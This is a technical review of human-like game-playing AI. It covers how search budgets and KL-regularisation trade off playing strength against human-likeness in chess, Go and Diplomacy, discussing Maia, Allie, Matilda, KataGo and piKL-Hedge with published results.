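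More search can change a program's play a great deal even if it finds nothing new. In the earlier example with three moves, 49 visits at c_puct = 1.4 gave A, B and C shares of 0.43, 0.33 and 0.24. With 799 visits and the same values, the formula gives 0.14, 0.14 and 0.72, so the program mostly plays C, the move that people play least. Raising c_puct to about 5.7 would restore the original shares.

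The exact equivalence depends on setting k to 0. If k is the number of legal moves, say 30 in a chess position, then c_puct = 2 at 800 playouts corresponds to about 0.77 at 50 playouts, rather than 0.5. Keeping λ constant from 50 to 800 playouts would then require raising c_puct from 2 to 5.2 rather than 8.1, so c_puct would still have to rise with the number of playouts.

Extra playouts also change the values. A longer search examines more replies and looks further ahead, so its estimate of each move's value usually becomes more accurate. That should make the program stronger, but whether it also makes the program more human-like depends on whose moves it is predicting. Suppose 40% of players choose a move with a hidden refutation, which a search of 50 playouts misses and one of 800 finds, and finding it lowers the move's value to 15 points below the best move. If c_puct rises to keep λ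 at 14 points, the program may cut the move's probability to about 20%. If c_puct stays at 2, it may cut it to about 8%. Either cut could improve the prediction for grandmasters, who would probably see the refutation, but both make it worse for beginners, and the second makes it much worse, because beginners would not see the refutation.

Even with λ held constant, more search probably improves prediction of the players' moves only until the program finds about as much as the players do. Reaching that point should take more search for strong players and in slow games.

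The formula for λ applies at every position in the tree, with the visits to that position in place of N. A position visited 20 times has a larger λ than the root with its 49 visits, so the replies in the search stay closer to human play than the final move does. Adding playouts at a fixed c_puct lowers λ at these positions too. The value of a move then shifts from its expected result against typical people towards its expected result against a careful opponent, so a trap that works on most humans is rated somewhat lower. Raising c_puct in proportion to the square root of the budget roughly prevents this shift in the parts of the tree with more visits.

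### Weakening an engine by limiting its search

Limiting an engine's search depth is the usual way to weaken it for human opponents, and the computer opponents on Lichess are versions of Stockfish that search to different depths. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* tested whether limiting the depth also makes Stockfish play more like a person, using 15 versions with depth limits from 1 to 15. Stockfish has no human model, so this was in effect a sweep of the search budget at λ = 0, though Stockfish searches differently from AlphaZero.

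All the versions predicted 1900-rated players better than weaker ones. Accuracy on the 1900-rated players' moves was 39.1% at depth 1, 35.4% at depth 5, 39.8% at depth 9, 40.6% at depth 11 and 41.1% at depth 15. From depth 5 onwards, deeper search made the engine both stronger and slightly more human-like. The versions at depths 11, 13 and 15 had nearly the same accuracy, although they differ considerably in strength. Even for fairly weak players, one of the strongest versions usually predicted moves best.

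There is no trade-off in that range, but only because every version is already far from human play. The Maia network for 1900-rated players matched 52.9% of the same moves. A shallow engine's mistakes apparently aren't the ones people make, while a deep engine at least finds the good moves that people also find. Reducing the search budget is therefore a poor substitute for a penalty for departing from a human model.

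### Early results in which search harmed prediction

*Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* also reported an early test of tree search with a human model, in which ten playouts lowered the accuracy of the Maia networks by 5 to 10 percentage points and adding more playouts made no difference. McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Personalized Models of Human Behavior in Chess*, cite this result as a reason to predict individual players' moves without search. They think the value function is the likely cause. The chance of winning is the right quantity for finding the best move, but it is hard to construct a value function that leads a search to the human move.

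Jacob and colleagues' results count against that explanation, because their search raised accuracy using the Maia networks' own estimates of who would win.

The standard engine parameters they blame are a more plausible cause, but c_puct alone probably can't account for so large a loss. With ten playouts, the moves share nine visits, so λ equals c_puct/3. A c_puct of 1 then gives the same λ as a c_puct of 2.3 at 50 playouts, which is close to the best setting for Maia1900. Reaching the lowest λ in Jacob and colleagues' sweep would take a c_puct of about 0.2, and even at that λ Maia1900 lost only 0.8 points and Maia1100 lost 3.7.

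It is also odd that extra playouts made no difference to accuracy. If c_puct stayed fixed, λ kept falling as the budget grew, so accuracy should have fallen further unless better value estimates happened to offset the effect of the lower λ.

With only nine visits, other details of the search may matter more. The leading move may be ahead by a single visit, so the value assigned to unvisited moves can decide which move is chosen. For example, if a program counts an unvisited move as a draw, then in a clearly losing position the untried moves look better than the ones it has examined, and the search spreads its playouts across them. It is unclear whether anything like this happened with Maia. The two results conflict less than they seem to because they come from different settings, but the λ formula does not explain the difference.

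### A larger loss in a study of elite players

A more recent experiment found an even bigger drop. Sogliuzzo, Rautureau and Piette (2026), in *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors*, tried to imitate 16 leading players of the twentieth century, including Capablanca, Fischer and Kasparov. They started from Maia-2, a single network for all rating levels that takes the player's level as an extra input. For each player they trained a new version of that input, starting from the one for ratings above 2000, and left the rest of the network unchanged. They then added a tree search with 100 playouts and c_puct = 1.5 that discarded any move with probability below 1%.

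| Version | Top-1 accuracy | Style divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Maia-2 | 45.0% | 0.159 |
| Maia-2 adapted to each player | 45.5% | 0.141 |
| Adapted Maia-2 with search | 26.3% | 0.101 |

Search reduced accuracy by 19.2 points compared with the same network without search. (The paper's figure of 18.7 is the drop from the original Maia-2.) So in at least 19% of the positions, the network's top-ranked move was the one the player chose, but search selected a different move.

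With 99 visits, λ is about 7.5 points, which again is not unusually low. It is the same as for a c_puct of 1.06 at 50 playouts, where search slightly improved the accuracy of Maia1900. At this λ, a move with a human probability of 10% can overtake one with 45% only if its value is at least 5 points higher, but between two moves of similar popularity a point or two may be enough. Errors of a few points in the value estimates could therefore lower accuracy a lot, and Maia-2's estimates may be less reliable in the games of elite players. A fault in the search program is another possible cause. Sogliuzzo and colleagues attribute the drop to broader exploration by the search, but Jacob and colleagues saw no such effect at a very similar λ.

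They argue that top-1 accuracy is the wrong measure of a player's style, because even the same person does not always choose the same move. They instead compare the kinds of moves a player makes over many games. They record the board before and after each move and use two neural and statistical compression methods to reduce this record to a point on a plane. They then divide the plane into a 15-by-15 grid and define a player's style as the share of moves that falls in each cell. The distance between two such distributions P and Q is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, ½·KL(P‖M) + ½·KL(Q‖M), where M is the average of P and Q. It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that do not overlap.

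By this measure, search made the program more like the players, reducing the average divergence from 0.141 to 0.101. The measure carries some information about who is playing, since two sets of games by the same player were at most 0.069 apart and games by different players were at least 0.101 apart. But even with search, the program was on average only about as close to its target player as the two most similar players in the study were to each other.

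A simpler explanation for the improvement is that the moves became more varied. In this test, the networks without search always played their most probable move, which leaves out the less common moves that people sometimes choose. Any added variety could bring the overall distribution of moves closer to the human one, even if the unusual moves were played in the wrong positions. Sogliuzzo and colleagues acknowledge that such smoothing may account for part of the result. Scoring a program that plays random legal moves, or one that samples from the network, would help to show how large that part is. The experiment did not measure playing strength, so it gives no point on the curve of strength against human-likeness.

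### Allie and search in proportion to human thinking time

Allie, which Zhang and colleagues tested against people online, comes closer to separating the budget from λ. Like people, it searches only briefly on routine moves and longer on difficult ones.

Allie is a transformer, the type of network used in language models. It reads a game as a sequence that starts with both players' ratings and the time control, followed by the moves. It represents a rating by blending two learned inputs, one for a rating of 500 and one for 3000, so it can adjust to any level in between. Zhang and colleagues trained it on 91 million Lichess blitz games from 2022, sampled so that each rating band had roughly equal weight. From these human games, it learned to predict the probability of each move in a position, the time a person would spend, and the result of the game. Its predicted thinking times have a correlation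 of 0.70 with the real ones but tend to be too short.

In the adaptive version, the number of playouts for each position is proportional to the predicted thinking time, with an average of 50. Zhang and colleagues make c_puct proportional to the square root of the number of playouts, which keeps λ constant. If c_puct were fixed, longer searches would be less regularised, and the program would depart most from human play in the positions where people think longest. They compared this version with one that always uses 50 playouts, so the two differ mainly in how they distribute playouts across positions.

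In the online trial, people played blitz games against four versions of Allie and a fifth program that used whichever Maia network suited the opponent's rating. Zhang and colleagues grouped the human players into 200-point rating bands. For each band, they calculated the program's performance rating and compared it with the opponents' average rating. The 49-point gap is the average of the absolute differences between these two ratings for the adaptive version of Allie.

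| Program | Top-1 accuracy | Average gap | Largest gap | Performance against 1100-rated players | Performance against 2500-rated players |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maia, nearest rating band | 51.6% | 146 | 336 | 1251 | 2138 |
| Allie, no search | 55.7% | 127 | 351 | 1134 | 2136 |
| Allie, 50 playouts for every move | 55.9% | 80 | 166 | 1180 | 2318 |
| Allie, adaptive search | 55.9% | 49 | 95 | 1196 | 2528 |

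Against players rated about 2500, the fixed search performed 182 points better than the network alone, and the adaptive search 392 points better. Neither search reduced accuracy. The fourth version of Allie had no search, always assumed a rating of 2500, and always played its most probable move. It performed at only 2260 against these players, so neither a higher target rating nor a lower temperature seems able to replace search at that level.

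The increase in accuracy from 55.7% to 55.9% is only slightly larger than the margin of error of 0.1 points on each figure. Adaptive search improved prediction only for players rated 2300 and above. Jacob and colleagues likewise found that search helped little with weak players and less in fast games than in slow ones. Allie's test consists of blitz games from the whole range of ratings, so a small average gain is expected. For blitz games in general, the main reason to use search is to increase playing strength. By comparison, doubling the size of the network added 0.3 points to accuracy. Monroe and colleagues gained much more from a new architecture. Their Maia-3 reached 57.1% on the same positions without search and with less than a quarter of Allie's parameters.

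Adaptive search brought Allie up to the level of its strongest opponents, but it also raised Allie's strength against the weakest ones, for whom the network alone was already too strong. Against opponents rated 1100, the excess grew from 34 points to 96. A larger λ or a smaller search budget for weak players might correct this. Jacob and colleagues' sweep also supported a larger λ for weaker players, but Zhang and colleagues did not vary λ by rating.

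Adaptive and fixed search both used 50 playouts on average and matched human moves equally often, but adaptive search performed 210 points better against 2500-rated players. This advantage is one of the least certain results in the table. A likely reason for it is that the network alone plays most routine positions well enough, so playouts there add little, while a few hundred in a critical position can prevent a blunder. Human thinking time seems to be a useful guide to which positions are critical.

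The results table gives no margins of error for the ratings, however. If the 7,483 games were spread evenly across the five programs and eight rating bands, each group would have about 190 games, and each performance figure would have a standard error of roughly 25 points. Players rated 2500 are in the top half a percent on Lichess, so the groups at that rating may well be smaller and their uncertainty larger. Because of this noise, even a program that matched its opponents perfectly would show an average gap of about 20 points with 190 games in each band. Much of the difference between 49 and 127 is probably real, but the difference between 49 and 80 is less certain.

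In a survey after the online games, 28.9% of participants strongly agreed that Allie was human-like, compared with 24.8% for Maia. Some complained of blunders late in the game and of long pauses when only one move was reasonable. Everyone knew they were playing a program, which makes these judgements hard to interpret. Zhang and colleagues suggest a test in which players do not know whether their opponent is a person.

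### The sweep that is still missing

No published experiment appears to vary the average search budget while holding λ constant and measure both strength and human-likeness. Allie's search holds λ constant, but both versions use the same average number of playouts. The Maia test with ten or more playouts measured only accuracy, and the Stockfish versions had no human model. Carlson found that deeper engine search made little difference to Matilda's predictions, but Matilda does not choose moves by regularised tree search.

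Existing results don't show how much of the human-likeness lost in a long search comes from looking too far ahead and how much from an unintended drop in λ. A direct test would run the same network with 50, 200 and 800 playouts at c_puct values of about 2, 4 and 8 respectively, to hold λ roughly constant, and then repeat the runs with c_puct fixed at 2. The first series would show the effect of better values alone, and the difference between the two series would show the effect of the lower λ. Running both on several rating bands would also show whether accuracy starts to fall with fewer playouts for weak players.

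## Chess and Go: combining a human model with a much stronger engine

Jacob et al. and Zhang et al. took their value estimates from human games. A superhuman engine such as Stockfish instead estimates the result when both sides play almost perfectly. Suppose a gambit wins 60% of games between 1900-rated players but loses to a precise defence that few of them would find. Estimates from human games give the gambit a high value, but the engine gives it a very low one, even though people keep playing it. Engine values should therefore increase the conflict between strength and human-likeness for most players. For the very strongest players, who find many such defences, engine values might instead improve the predictions.

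### Where Maia-3 weakens

Monroe and colleagues trained Maia-3 on Lichess blitz games from January 2023 to July 2025, sampling them so that every skill level had equal weight. The network receives the current board, the previous seven and both players' ratings, and predicts the next move without search. Its lead over earlier human models grows with the players' rating.

Carlson tested the full-size Maia-3 network on rapid games, which are slower than blitz. It matched 52.1% of the moves of players rated 900 to 1200, 55.1% at 1500 to 1800, 58.8% at 2100 to 2300 and 61.2% at 2500 to 2800, but only 58.0% above 2800. Accuracy probably rises at first because strong players agree with each other more often. A smaller version of Maia-3 also became less accurate at the top, matching 62.9% of moves at 2700 to 2800 but 59.8% at 2900 to 3000, in a mix of blitz and rapid games from which Carlson had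 removed known engine accounts.

The likely cause is a shortage of training data. Each 100-point band up to 2600 supplies the same amount of data, but all players above 2600 share a single band. In one middlegame position, Carlson raised both ratings from 2400 to 3200, and the probability of Maia-3's top move fell from 65% to 27%. Maia-3 was trained on too few games at that level to make such a large change trustworthy.

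### How Matilda uses the engine

Matilda starts with the sixteen moves that the smaller Maia-3 considers most probable. Stockfish scores each of them, searching to depth 14 or for ten seconds at most. A small network then looks at all sixteen together. For each move it receives the human model's probability and rank, Stockfish's score and rank, and how far the move falls short of the engine's best. It also receives a summary of the position and the time control. Its output is a correction δ(a) for each move, and the final policy is

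π(a) = τ(a) · exp(δ(a)) / Z,

with a correction of zero for every move outside the sixteen.

This is the closed form of the regularised objective with δ(a) in place of Q(a)/λ. In a KL-regularised search, the correction is the move's value divided by λ, which is the same in every position. Matilda instead learns its corrections in training, where the only goal is to make the moves that people played as probable as possible. If players at some level ignore a fine point that Stockfish detects, the network can learn to ignore it too.

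Matilda therefore has no λ to lower, and nothing in its training rewards strong play. It is trained to predict human moves as well as the engine's evidence allows, so it yields one operating point instead of a curve. Carlson measured the human-likeness of that point but not its playing strength. The program can play games through standard chess software, but the paper reports no matches.

### Results by rating

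Carlson tested Matilda on about 1.56 million decisions by players rated 2500 or higher. The table below gives the reduction in cross-entropy compared with Maia-3. The last column comes from a separate test, described below, that isolates the effect of the engine scores.

| Rating | Decisions | All games | Blitz only | Effect of engine scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2500–2600 | 723,280 | 0.5% | – | – |
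| 2600–2700 | 283,467 | 0.6% | – | – |
| 2700–2800 | 113,470 | 0.6% | 0.4% | – |
| 2800–2900 | 313,492 | 4.3% | 4.2% | 2.3% |
| 2900–3000 | 89,426 | 11.9% | 11.6% | 5.1% |
| above 3000 | 36,650 | 21.9% | 18.5% | 9.6% |

For players rated above 3000, cross-entropy falls by 21.9%, from 1.165 to 0.910, which lowers perplexity from 3.2 to 2.5. This group has only 105 players, and resampling them gives a range of 17.8% to 26.1% for the reduction. Top-1 accuracy rises from 61.1% to 68.2%, a slightly larger gain than the six points in blitz alone. Jacob and colleagues' best search cut Maia1900's cross-entropy by only 1.5%, but that network was predicting players from its own training band.

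The jump at 2800 is partly a result of the design. Carlson ran Stockfish on all positions from players rated above 2800, but only on rapid games for players below that. Almost all the decisions between 2500 and 2800 come from blitz, so Matilda had no engine scores for them. The small gains in that range are therefore not evidence that engine scores are useless for 2600-rated players. In the rapid games of players rated 2700 to 2800, which had engine scores, the gain was 6.8%, though some of that may only make up for Maia-3's lack of training on rapid games. The steady rise above 2800 is more informative, because engine scores were available throughout.

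### How much the engine contributes

To isolate the engine's effect, Carlson trained two versions of the small network on the same games above 2800, with the same random seed, and gave engine scores to only one. The version without scores improved on Maia-3 by about 0.5%, so extra games by elite players and a new network on top of Maia-3 helped little by themselves, at least at this scale. The scores added 2.3%, 5.1% and 9.6% in the three bands.

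These two networks had less training than the final Matilda, whose gain above 3000 is about twice that of the better of the two. The engine's share of the full 21.9% is therefore unknown. A version without engine scores, trained on all the data, might have learned more about elite players than the small one did.

The choice of engine makes little difference below 3000. Carlson replaced Stockfish with Lc0, an engine trained by self-play, and let it search 800 positions per decision. Its scores added 2.5% at 2800 to 2900 and 5.1% at 2900 to 3000, about the same as Stockfish's. Above 3000 they added 6.6%, compared with 9.6% for Stockfish, and Carlson points out that such a short search is much weaker than Stockfish's. In a separate test, raising Stockfish's depth from 14 to 21 changed almost nothing below 3000 but increased the gain above 3000 from 18.0% to 19.9%. More accurate engine scores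 seem to help only in predicting the very best players.

Carlson estimated how much each position would benefit from engine search before running any, using the shape of Maia-3's probabilities, the players' ratings, the clock and the stage of the game. Using half the computing time on the positions with the highest estimates kept 82% of the gain, compared with 51% when positions were chosen without them. Allie's search, which is proportional to human thinking time, relies on a similar idea.

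### Whether the gain comes from human calculation

Carlson attributes the gain to Maia-3 proposing the moves an expert would consider at a glance and the engine checking them, as the expert then would. If so, the gain should be concentrated in positions where the move Maia-3 rates most likely has a tactical flaw. In about 5% of decisions by players rated above 2800, Stockfish rated that move at least a pawn worse than the best one. From the published figures, these positions account for roughly a third of the effect of the engine scores, about six times their share of decisions. Players above 2800 avoided the flawed move 69% of the time, and those above 3000 avoided it 83% of the time, against a baseline of 35%.

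Carlson's largest gain, 41%, is weaker evidence because it covers only the 886 decisions in which Maia-3's top move was flawed and the person played Stockfish's top move. In the other decisions where Maia-3's top move was flawed, the engine scores made the predictions 3.8% worse.

Strong players may also reject a flawed move without calculating. A grandmaster could recognise the danger from thousands of similar positions, while Maia-3 has seen too few elite games to learn the pattern. Engine scores would improve the prediction whether the player calculates or recognises the danger. Carlson acknowledges that studies by the psychologist Adriaan de Groot found that masters calculate little more than weaker players.

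Matilda's gain was 4.1% when the player had less than ten seconds left and 2.6% when the player had more than a minute. If the gain came from people's calculation, it should be larger when they have more time to calculate, as Jacob and colleagues found with slower time controls. But Monroe and colleagues left moves made with less than 30 seconds on the clock out of Maia-3's training, so Matilda may be making up for that gap. The larger gain in rapid games, 32.3% at ratings above 3000, may also come from a gap in training, since Maia-3 learned only from blitz.

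#### Hidden engine use

Before filtering, official engine accounts and accounts that Lichess had flagged made up 59% to 77% of the data at ratings of 2900 to 3000, and 76% to 98% above 3000. Carlson removed 2,892 such accounts, but this can't remove undetected engine users. The comparison with and without engine scores doesn't rule them out either, because engine scores should predict their moves especially well.

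Carlson replies that the gain is widespread, with 91% of the players above 3000 becoming easier to predict. A handful of accounts is therefore unlikely to have produced the result. Between 2900 and 3000, however, the most active players raise the average to 11.9%, while the typical player gains 7.0%.

Of six accounts known to belong to grandmasters, five show smaller gains than the average for their rating band. The gain is 6.2% for Magnus Carlsen, who is rated above 3000 in these games, and 5.5% and 4.4% for Alireza Firouzja and Daniil Dubov, who are rated between 2900 and 3000. The exception is Matthias Bluebaum, whose gain of 4.8% is slightly above the 4.3% average for players rated 2800 to 2900. Six accounts are too few to show that hidden engine use inflates the averages, and Carlsen's figure is based on only 373 moves. Still, if engine scores helped mainly by reproducing elite calculation,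 one might expect these players to benefit at least as much as others in their bands.

#### Openings learned from engines

Memorised openings explain little of the gain above 3000, although strong players do memorise engine-approved lines, which would also make engine scores good predictors. Matilda improves the predictions by only 0.24% in the opening moves it covers, up to the tenth half-move, and by 3% to 4% from the middlegame on. When Carlson removed every test decision in which the same player had made the same move in the same position in the training data, the gain above 3000 fell only from 21.9% to 20.9%.

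### The same method in Go

For Go, Carlson replaced Maia-3 with KataGo's human-trained network and Stockfish with a search by one of KataGo's self-play networks. The table shows how much the search scores changed cross-entropy, again measured with pairs of networks trained on the same data.

| Players | Effect of search scores | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Amateurs, 5–6 dan, 2005–2015 | −0.1% | −0.3 to 0.0 |
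| Amateurs, 7 dan and above, 2005–2015 | 0.0% | −0.1 to 0.2 |
| Professionals, 2014–2015 | 1.8% | 1.2 to 2.5 |
| Professionals, 2025 | 2.2% | 1.6 to 2.9 |

The games from 2014 and 2015 are the best evidence against hidden engine use and engine-trained habits as explanations for why search scores help predict human moves. Professionals played these games in official tournaments before AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2016, so they had no superhuman program to copy or learn from. Search scores still made their moves easier to predict. The effect is far smaller than in elite chess, but the Go network had much better data on professionals than Maia-3 had on players above 3000.

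The similar result for 2025 suggests that studying engines has not greatly changed the size of the effect. The human network may include some of what professionals have learned from engines, because it takes the year of the game as an input. The release announcement, *KataGo v1.15.x*, reports that the network's predictions for the 3-3 invasion, an early move into the corner, change sharply between 2017 and 2018.

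The result for amateurs is less reliable. For each professional position, KataGo searched sixteen candidate moves separately, with 150 visits each. For each amateur position, it ran a single search of 100 visits, which left about two thirds of the candidates without a score. Carlson therefore concludes only that this method did not detect an effect for amateurs. The method could also miss a benefit confined to a few sharp positions. It would be surprising if engine evidence were useless for predicting strong amateurs, since Jacob and colleagues found that a short search helped predict even club players in chess.

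### Blending two policies

A simpler method mixes the human model with the policy of a self-play network and uses no search at all. Ogawa, Hsueh and Ikeda (2024), in *More Human-Like Gameplay by Blending Policies From Supervised and Reinforcement Learning*, tried this in chess, Go and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. If σ is the self-play network's policy, their blend is

π(a) = τ(a)^α · σ(a)^(1−α) / Z.

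The formula gives the human model at α = 1 and the self-play network at α = 0. It is again the regularised closed form, with ln(σ(a)/τ(a)) as the value of a move and λ = 1/(1−α). A move has a positive value if the self-play network gives it a higher probability than the human model does.

Multiplying the probabilities can rank moves differently from averaging them. Suppose the human model gives a blunder 50% and a sound move 30%, while the self-play network gives them 0.1% and 60%. At α = 0.8, multiplying makes the sound move more than twice as likely as the blunder. Averaging with the same weights puts the blunder first, at 40% against 36%. In preliminary tests, Ogawa and colleagues found that multiplying predicted human moves better.

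*Data-Efficient Human-Like Policies at the Group and Individual Levels* (Ogawa, 2026) reports that blending raised top-1 accuracy in the three games by 0.3 to 2.9 points for intermediate players and by 2.0 to 6.0 points for advanced ones. The main human models had little training data; in chess, each learned from 120,000 games, 1% of the number used to train an original Maia network. With the original Maia networks, the gain was 0.2 to 1.1 points. Ogawa chose α separately for each group of players, in steps of 0.01, and found that its exact value had little effect on the results.

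Jacob and colleagues' search improved the Maia networks by the same 0.2 to 1.1 points on players from each network's own rating band, so a program doesn't have to look ahead during the game to get this improvement. The self-play network was trained on the results of a huge number of searches, and its output reflects them even without a new search. In Go, Ogawa found the blend more accurate than a KL-regularised search. These results weaken the case that search predicts people's moves better because it imitates their calculation, since information about which moves are good seems to be enough.

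Sweeping α from 1 to 0 would gradually turn a human-like program into a much stronger one. Ogawa and colleagues plotted such a sweep for weaker and stronger players in each game, but they measured human-likeness, as top-1 accuracy, and not the playing strength at each setting.

### KataGo's human network

KataGo uses a single human-trained network for all levels. The user chooses an amateur rank, from 20 kyu for near-beginners through 1 kyu and 1 dan up to 9 dan, or a year of professional play between 1800 and 2023. KataGo's *New Human-like Play and Analysis* explains that this network normally runs alongside a much stronger self-play network, so the program can either imitate a rank directly or combine human-like choices with the stronger network's search.

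The setting humanSLChosenMovePiklLambda acts as λ in the exponential formula, so a small value suppresses moves that the search evaluates as mistakes. This setup combines a human model and superhuman value estimates with an adjustable weight between them, which is close to the arrangement where playing strength and human-likeness should conflict most.

Hsueh and Ikeda (2024), in *Is KataGo HumanSL All You Need for Imitating Human Players' Moves*, tested the human network without search on 1,000 games per rank from the Fox Go server. When they set the network to the players' rank, its top-1 accuracy was 40.0% at 16 kyu, 47.4% at 1 kyu and 56.3% at 9 dan.

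Hsueh and Ikeda also measured its strength against three programs of roughly known rank, setting the human network to each opponent's rank.

| Opponent | Win rate, most probable move | Win rate, sampled move |
|---|---|---|
| GNU Go, about 8 kyu | 82.5% | 28.0% |
| Pachi, 3 kyu | 97.5% | 38.5% |
| Pachi, 2 dan | 96.0% | 24.5% |

Playing the most probable move instead of sampling adds about 430 to 750 Elo points here. Top-1 accuracy, the most common measure of human-likeness, is the same either way, so it does not reflect this large difference in strength. Raising the move probabilities to a power between 1.05 and 1.2 before sampling brought the win rates close to 50% in all three matches, though each match had only 100 games and used a slightly modified network.

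People on the Fox server play near the opponent's last move more often than the network predicts. Hsueh and Ikeda gave nearby moves extra weight, which raised prediction accuracy by 6.8 points at 16 kyu and 1.5 points at 9 dan, with little effect on strength. For the weaker players, this gain is far larger than what a short search adds in chess, even though the change uses no information about which moves are good. An improvement over a human model may therefore reflect a flaw in that model as much as it reflects how people think.

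Hsueh and Ikeda blended the human network with KataGo's self-play network, which raised accuracy on professional games from 55.5% to 56.8% for 2012 and from 56.6% to 58.6% for 2022. Each figure comes from 1,000 games, so chance probably doesn't explain the larger gain in 2022. Professionals may have learned to play somewhat more like the self-play network by then. If so, superhuman play looks more human over time as professionals study engines, although Carlson found no clear difference between eras in the effect of search scores.

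One configuration in KataGo's *New Human-like Play and Analysis + more bugfixes* combines the 9-dan setting with search. The developer describes the result as "very strong (possibly mildly-superhuman) play" that keeps some of the human network's style. It could be the closest Go setting to both superhuman and human-like play, but the release notes include neither a win rate nor an accuracy on human games.

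## Diplomacy: changing the weight on the human model

Diplomacy players move simultaneously, so the value of a program's orders depends on what the other players do. The penalty for departing from the human model therefore affects the program's predictions of the other players as well as its own play. Jacob and colleagues found that a small penalty made their program stronger and more human-like than no penalty.

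### The game and its score

The board is a map of Europe divided into 75 provinces, 34 of which contain supply centres. Each of the seven players starts with three or four centres and the same number of units, and a player who controls 18 centres wins. Every turn, all the players secretly write an order for each of their units, then reveal the orders simultaneously. A unit can hold its province, move to a neighbouring one, carry an army across water, or support the attack or defence of another unit, including another player's. It is hard to win without support from other players. In the full game, players negotiate between turns. The experiments use the "no-press" version, which allows no messages, so players can signal only through their orders.

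Under sum-of-squares scoring, an outright winner gets one point. Many games end in a draw, and the players then split the point in proportion to the squares of their centre counts. If four players survive with 10, 8, 8 and 8 centres, the leader has 29% of the centres but gets 100/292, or 34%, of the point.

### Why tree search does not apply

Suppose one army can defend either of two centres, and a neighbour can attack either. If a search tree lets the defender choose first, the attacker always attacks the other centre and the defence looks hopeless, but if the attacker chooses first, the defence looks perfect. In the real game neither player sees the other's order, and both do best to choose partly at random. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022), the paper on a later program, Diplodocus, calls Monte Carlo tree search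 unsound for games of this kind.

The number of possible actions is another obstacle. An action in Diplomacy is a complete set of orders, one for each of a player's units, and a unit has 26 valid orders on average. That makes about 17,600 combinations for three units and 140 trillion for ten.

*Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (Gray, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) describes SearchBot, a program that searches only one turn ahead, over a short list of actions for each player. It computes an approximate Nash equilibrium among these actions. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing only their own policy. SearchBot has no penalty for departing from human play. In 116 anonymous games on a Diplomacy website, it scored 26.6% on average, with a standard error of 3.2 points.

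### The piKL-Hedge search

Jacob and colleagues kept this one-turn search and added the penalty. Their algorithm, piKL-Hedge, modifies an older method called Hedge, which repeatedly shifts probability towards the actions that have done best so far. On each turn, the program goes through these steps:

1. It draws up to 30 of the most likely actions for each player from the human model. The limit is lower for a player with few units, at 3.5 actions per unit.
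2. It gives every player a starting policy over these candidate actions.
3. It samples one action for each player from the current policies. For each player in turn, it then works out how well every candidate would have done against the six actions sampled for the others. A value network trained on human games estimates the resulting scores.
4. It updates all seven policies and returns to step 3, for 512 iterations in total.
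5. It averages its own policy over the iterations and plays an action sampled from that average.

With 30 candidate actions per player, there are about 22 billion joint actions, but sampling limits each iteration to 210 evaluations.

Let Q(a) be the average value of action a over the iterations so far. With its terms rearranged, the update rule for the policy at iteration t is

π(a) ∝ exp[ (Q(a) + λ·ln τ(a)) / (λ + 1/(ηt)) ],

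where η is a learning rate. As t grows, 1/(ηt) shrinks towards zero and the rule approaches the closed form given earlier, τ(a)·exp(Q(a)/λ). With λ = 0, it is ordinary Hedge. The same rule applies to all seven players, so a large λ makes the search predict human-like play from the opponents too.

Action values are scores between 0 and 1. At λ = 0.1, the search multiplies the human model's odds of one action over another by 2.7 if the first is worth 10 percentage points more. That is a large difference for a single turn when the average score is 14.3%. At λ = 0.001, a difference of 0.1 percentage points has the same effect.

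The term 1/(ηt) limits how much very small values of λ can matter. Jacob and colleagues set η to 10/3 divided by σ√t, where σ measures how much a player's average result varies between iterations. After 512 iterations, 1/(ηt) is about 0.013σ. If σ were 5 percentage points (an assumed figure), this would be about 0.0007, much larger than a λ of 0.0001 or 0.00001. With λ that small, the search should behave almost like unregularised Hedge.

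### What the two theorems guarantee

Jacob and colleagues prove a result about each side of the trade-off. The first bounds the distance between a player's average policy and the human model after T iterations:

KL(π‖τ) ≤ (R/T + D)/λ.

R is the player's regret, which is how much more the best fixed policy would have earned over all the iterations, with the penalty included. D is the range of possible rewards. Since R/T tends to zero, the bound tends to D/λ, so doubling λ halves the greatest possible distance. The theorem holds for any number of players, so it covers Diplomacy.

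The bound is numerically very loose. If D is 1, the full range of the score, the bound allows a KL divergence of 10 at λ = 0.1. A program could reach that only by always playing an action to which the human model gives a probability of about 1 in 22,000. Values within a single turn probably span much less than 1, which would tighten the bound, but at λ = 0.001 it would still rule out almost nothing.

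The second theorem concerns strength. If both players in a two-player zero-sum game use piKL-Hedge, their average policies approach a λβ-approximate Nash equilibrium of the original game, without the penalty. At such an equilibrium, neither player could gain more than λβ by switching to another policy. Here β is the largest value of ln(1/τ(a)) among the available actions, so it depends on the action people are least likely to choose. If that action has a human probability of 0.001, β is 6.9, and the possible gain is at most 0.7 percentage points at λ = 0.001 but 69 points at λ = 0.1.

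Jacob and colleagues illustrate this with Colonel Blotto, a two-player game in which each side secretly divides ten coins among three fields and tries to win the most fields. As λ rises, the policy moves closer to the anchor policy and becomes easier to exploit.

The second theorem does not cover Diplomacy, which has seven players. With more than two players, Hedge guarantees only a weaker condition called a coarse correlated equilibrium, which concerns the players' joint behaviour during the search. If each player then acts independently on their own average policy, the result need not be an equilibrium at all. The proofs also assume a constant learning rate, but the rate in the experiments changed between iterations. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether a given λ makes the program strong in Diplomacy.

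### The sweep against six copies of the human model

Jacob and colleagues played one copy of each version of the program against six copies of the human model, and one copy of the human model against six copies of the program. They compared the program with two unregularised searches that used the same networks: ordinary Hedge and RMBot, an improved version of SearchBot, which uses regret matching. Regret matching gives each action probability in proportion to how much better it would have done than the current policy.

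| Search | One program against six human models | One human model against six programs |
|---|---|---|
| λ = 0.1 | 21.1% | 8.3% |
| λ = 0.01 | 44.2% | 2.5% |
| λ = 0.001 | 52.7% | 1.8% |
| λ = 0.0001 | 49.7% | 2.1% |
| λ = 0.00001 | 46.9% | 1.6% |
| Hedge (λ = 0) | 46.5% | 1.5% |
| Regret matching (λ = 0) | 46.2% | 1.4% |

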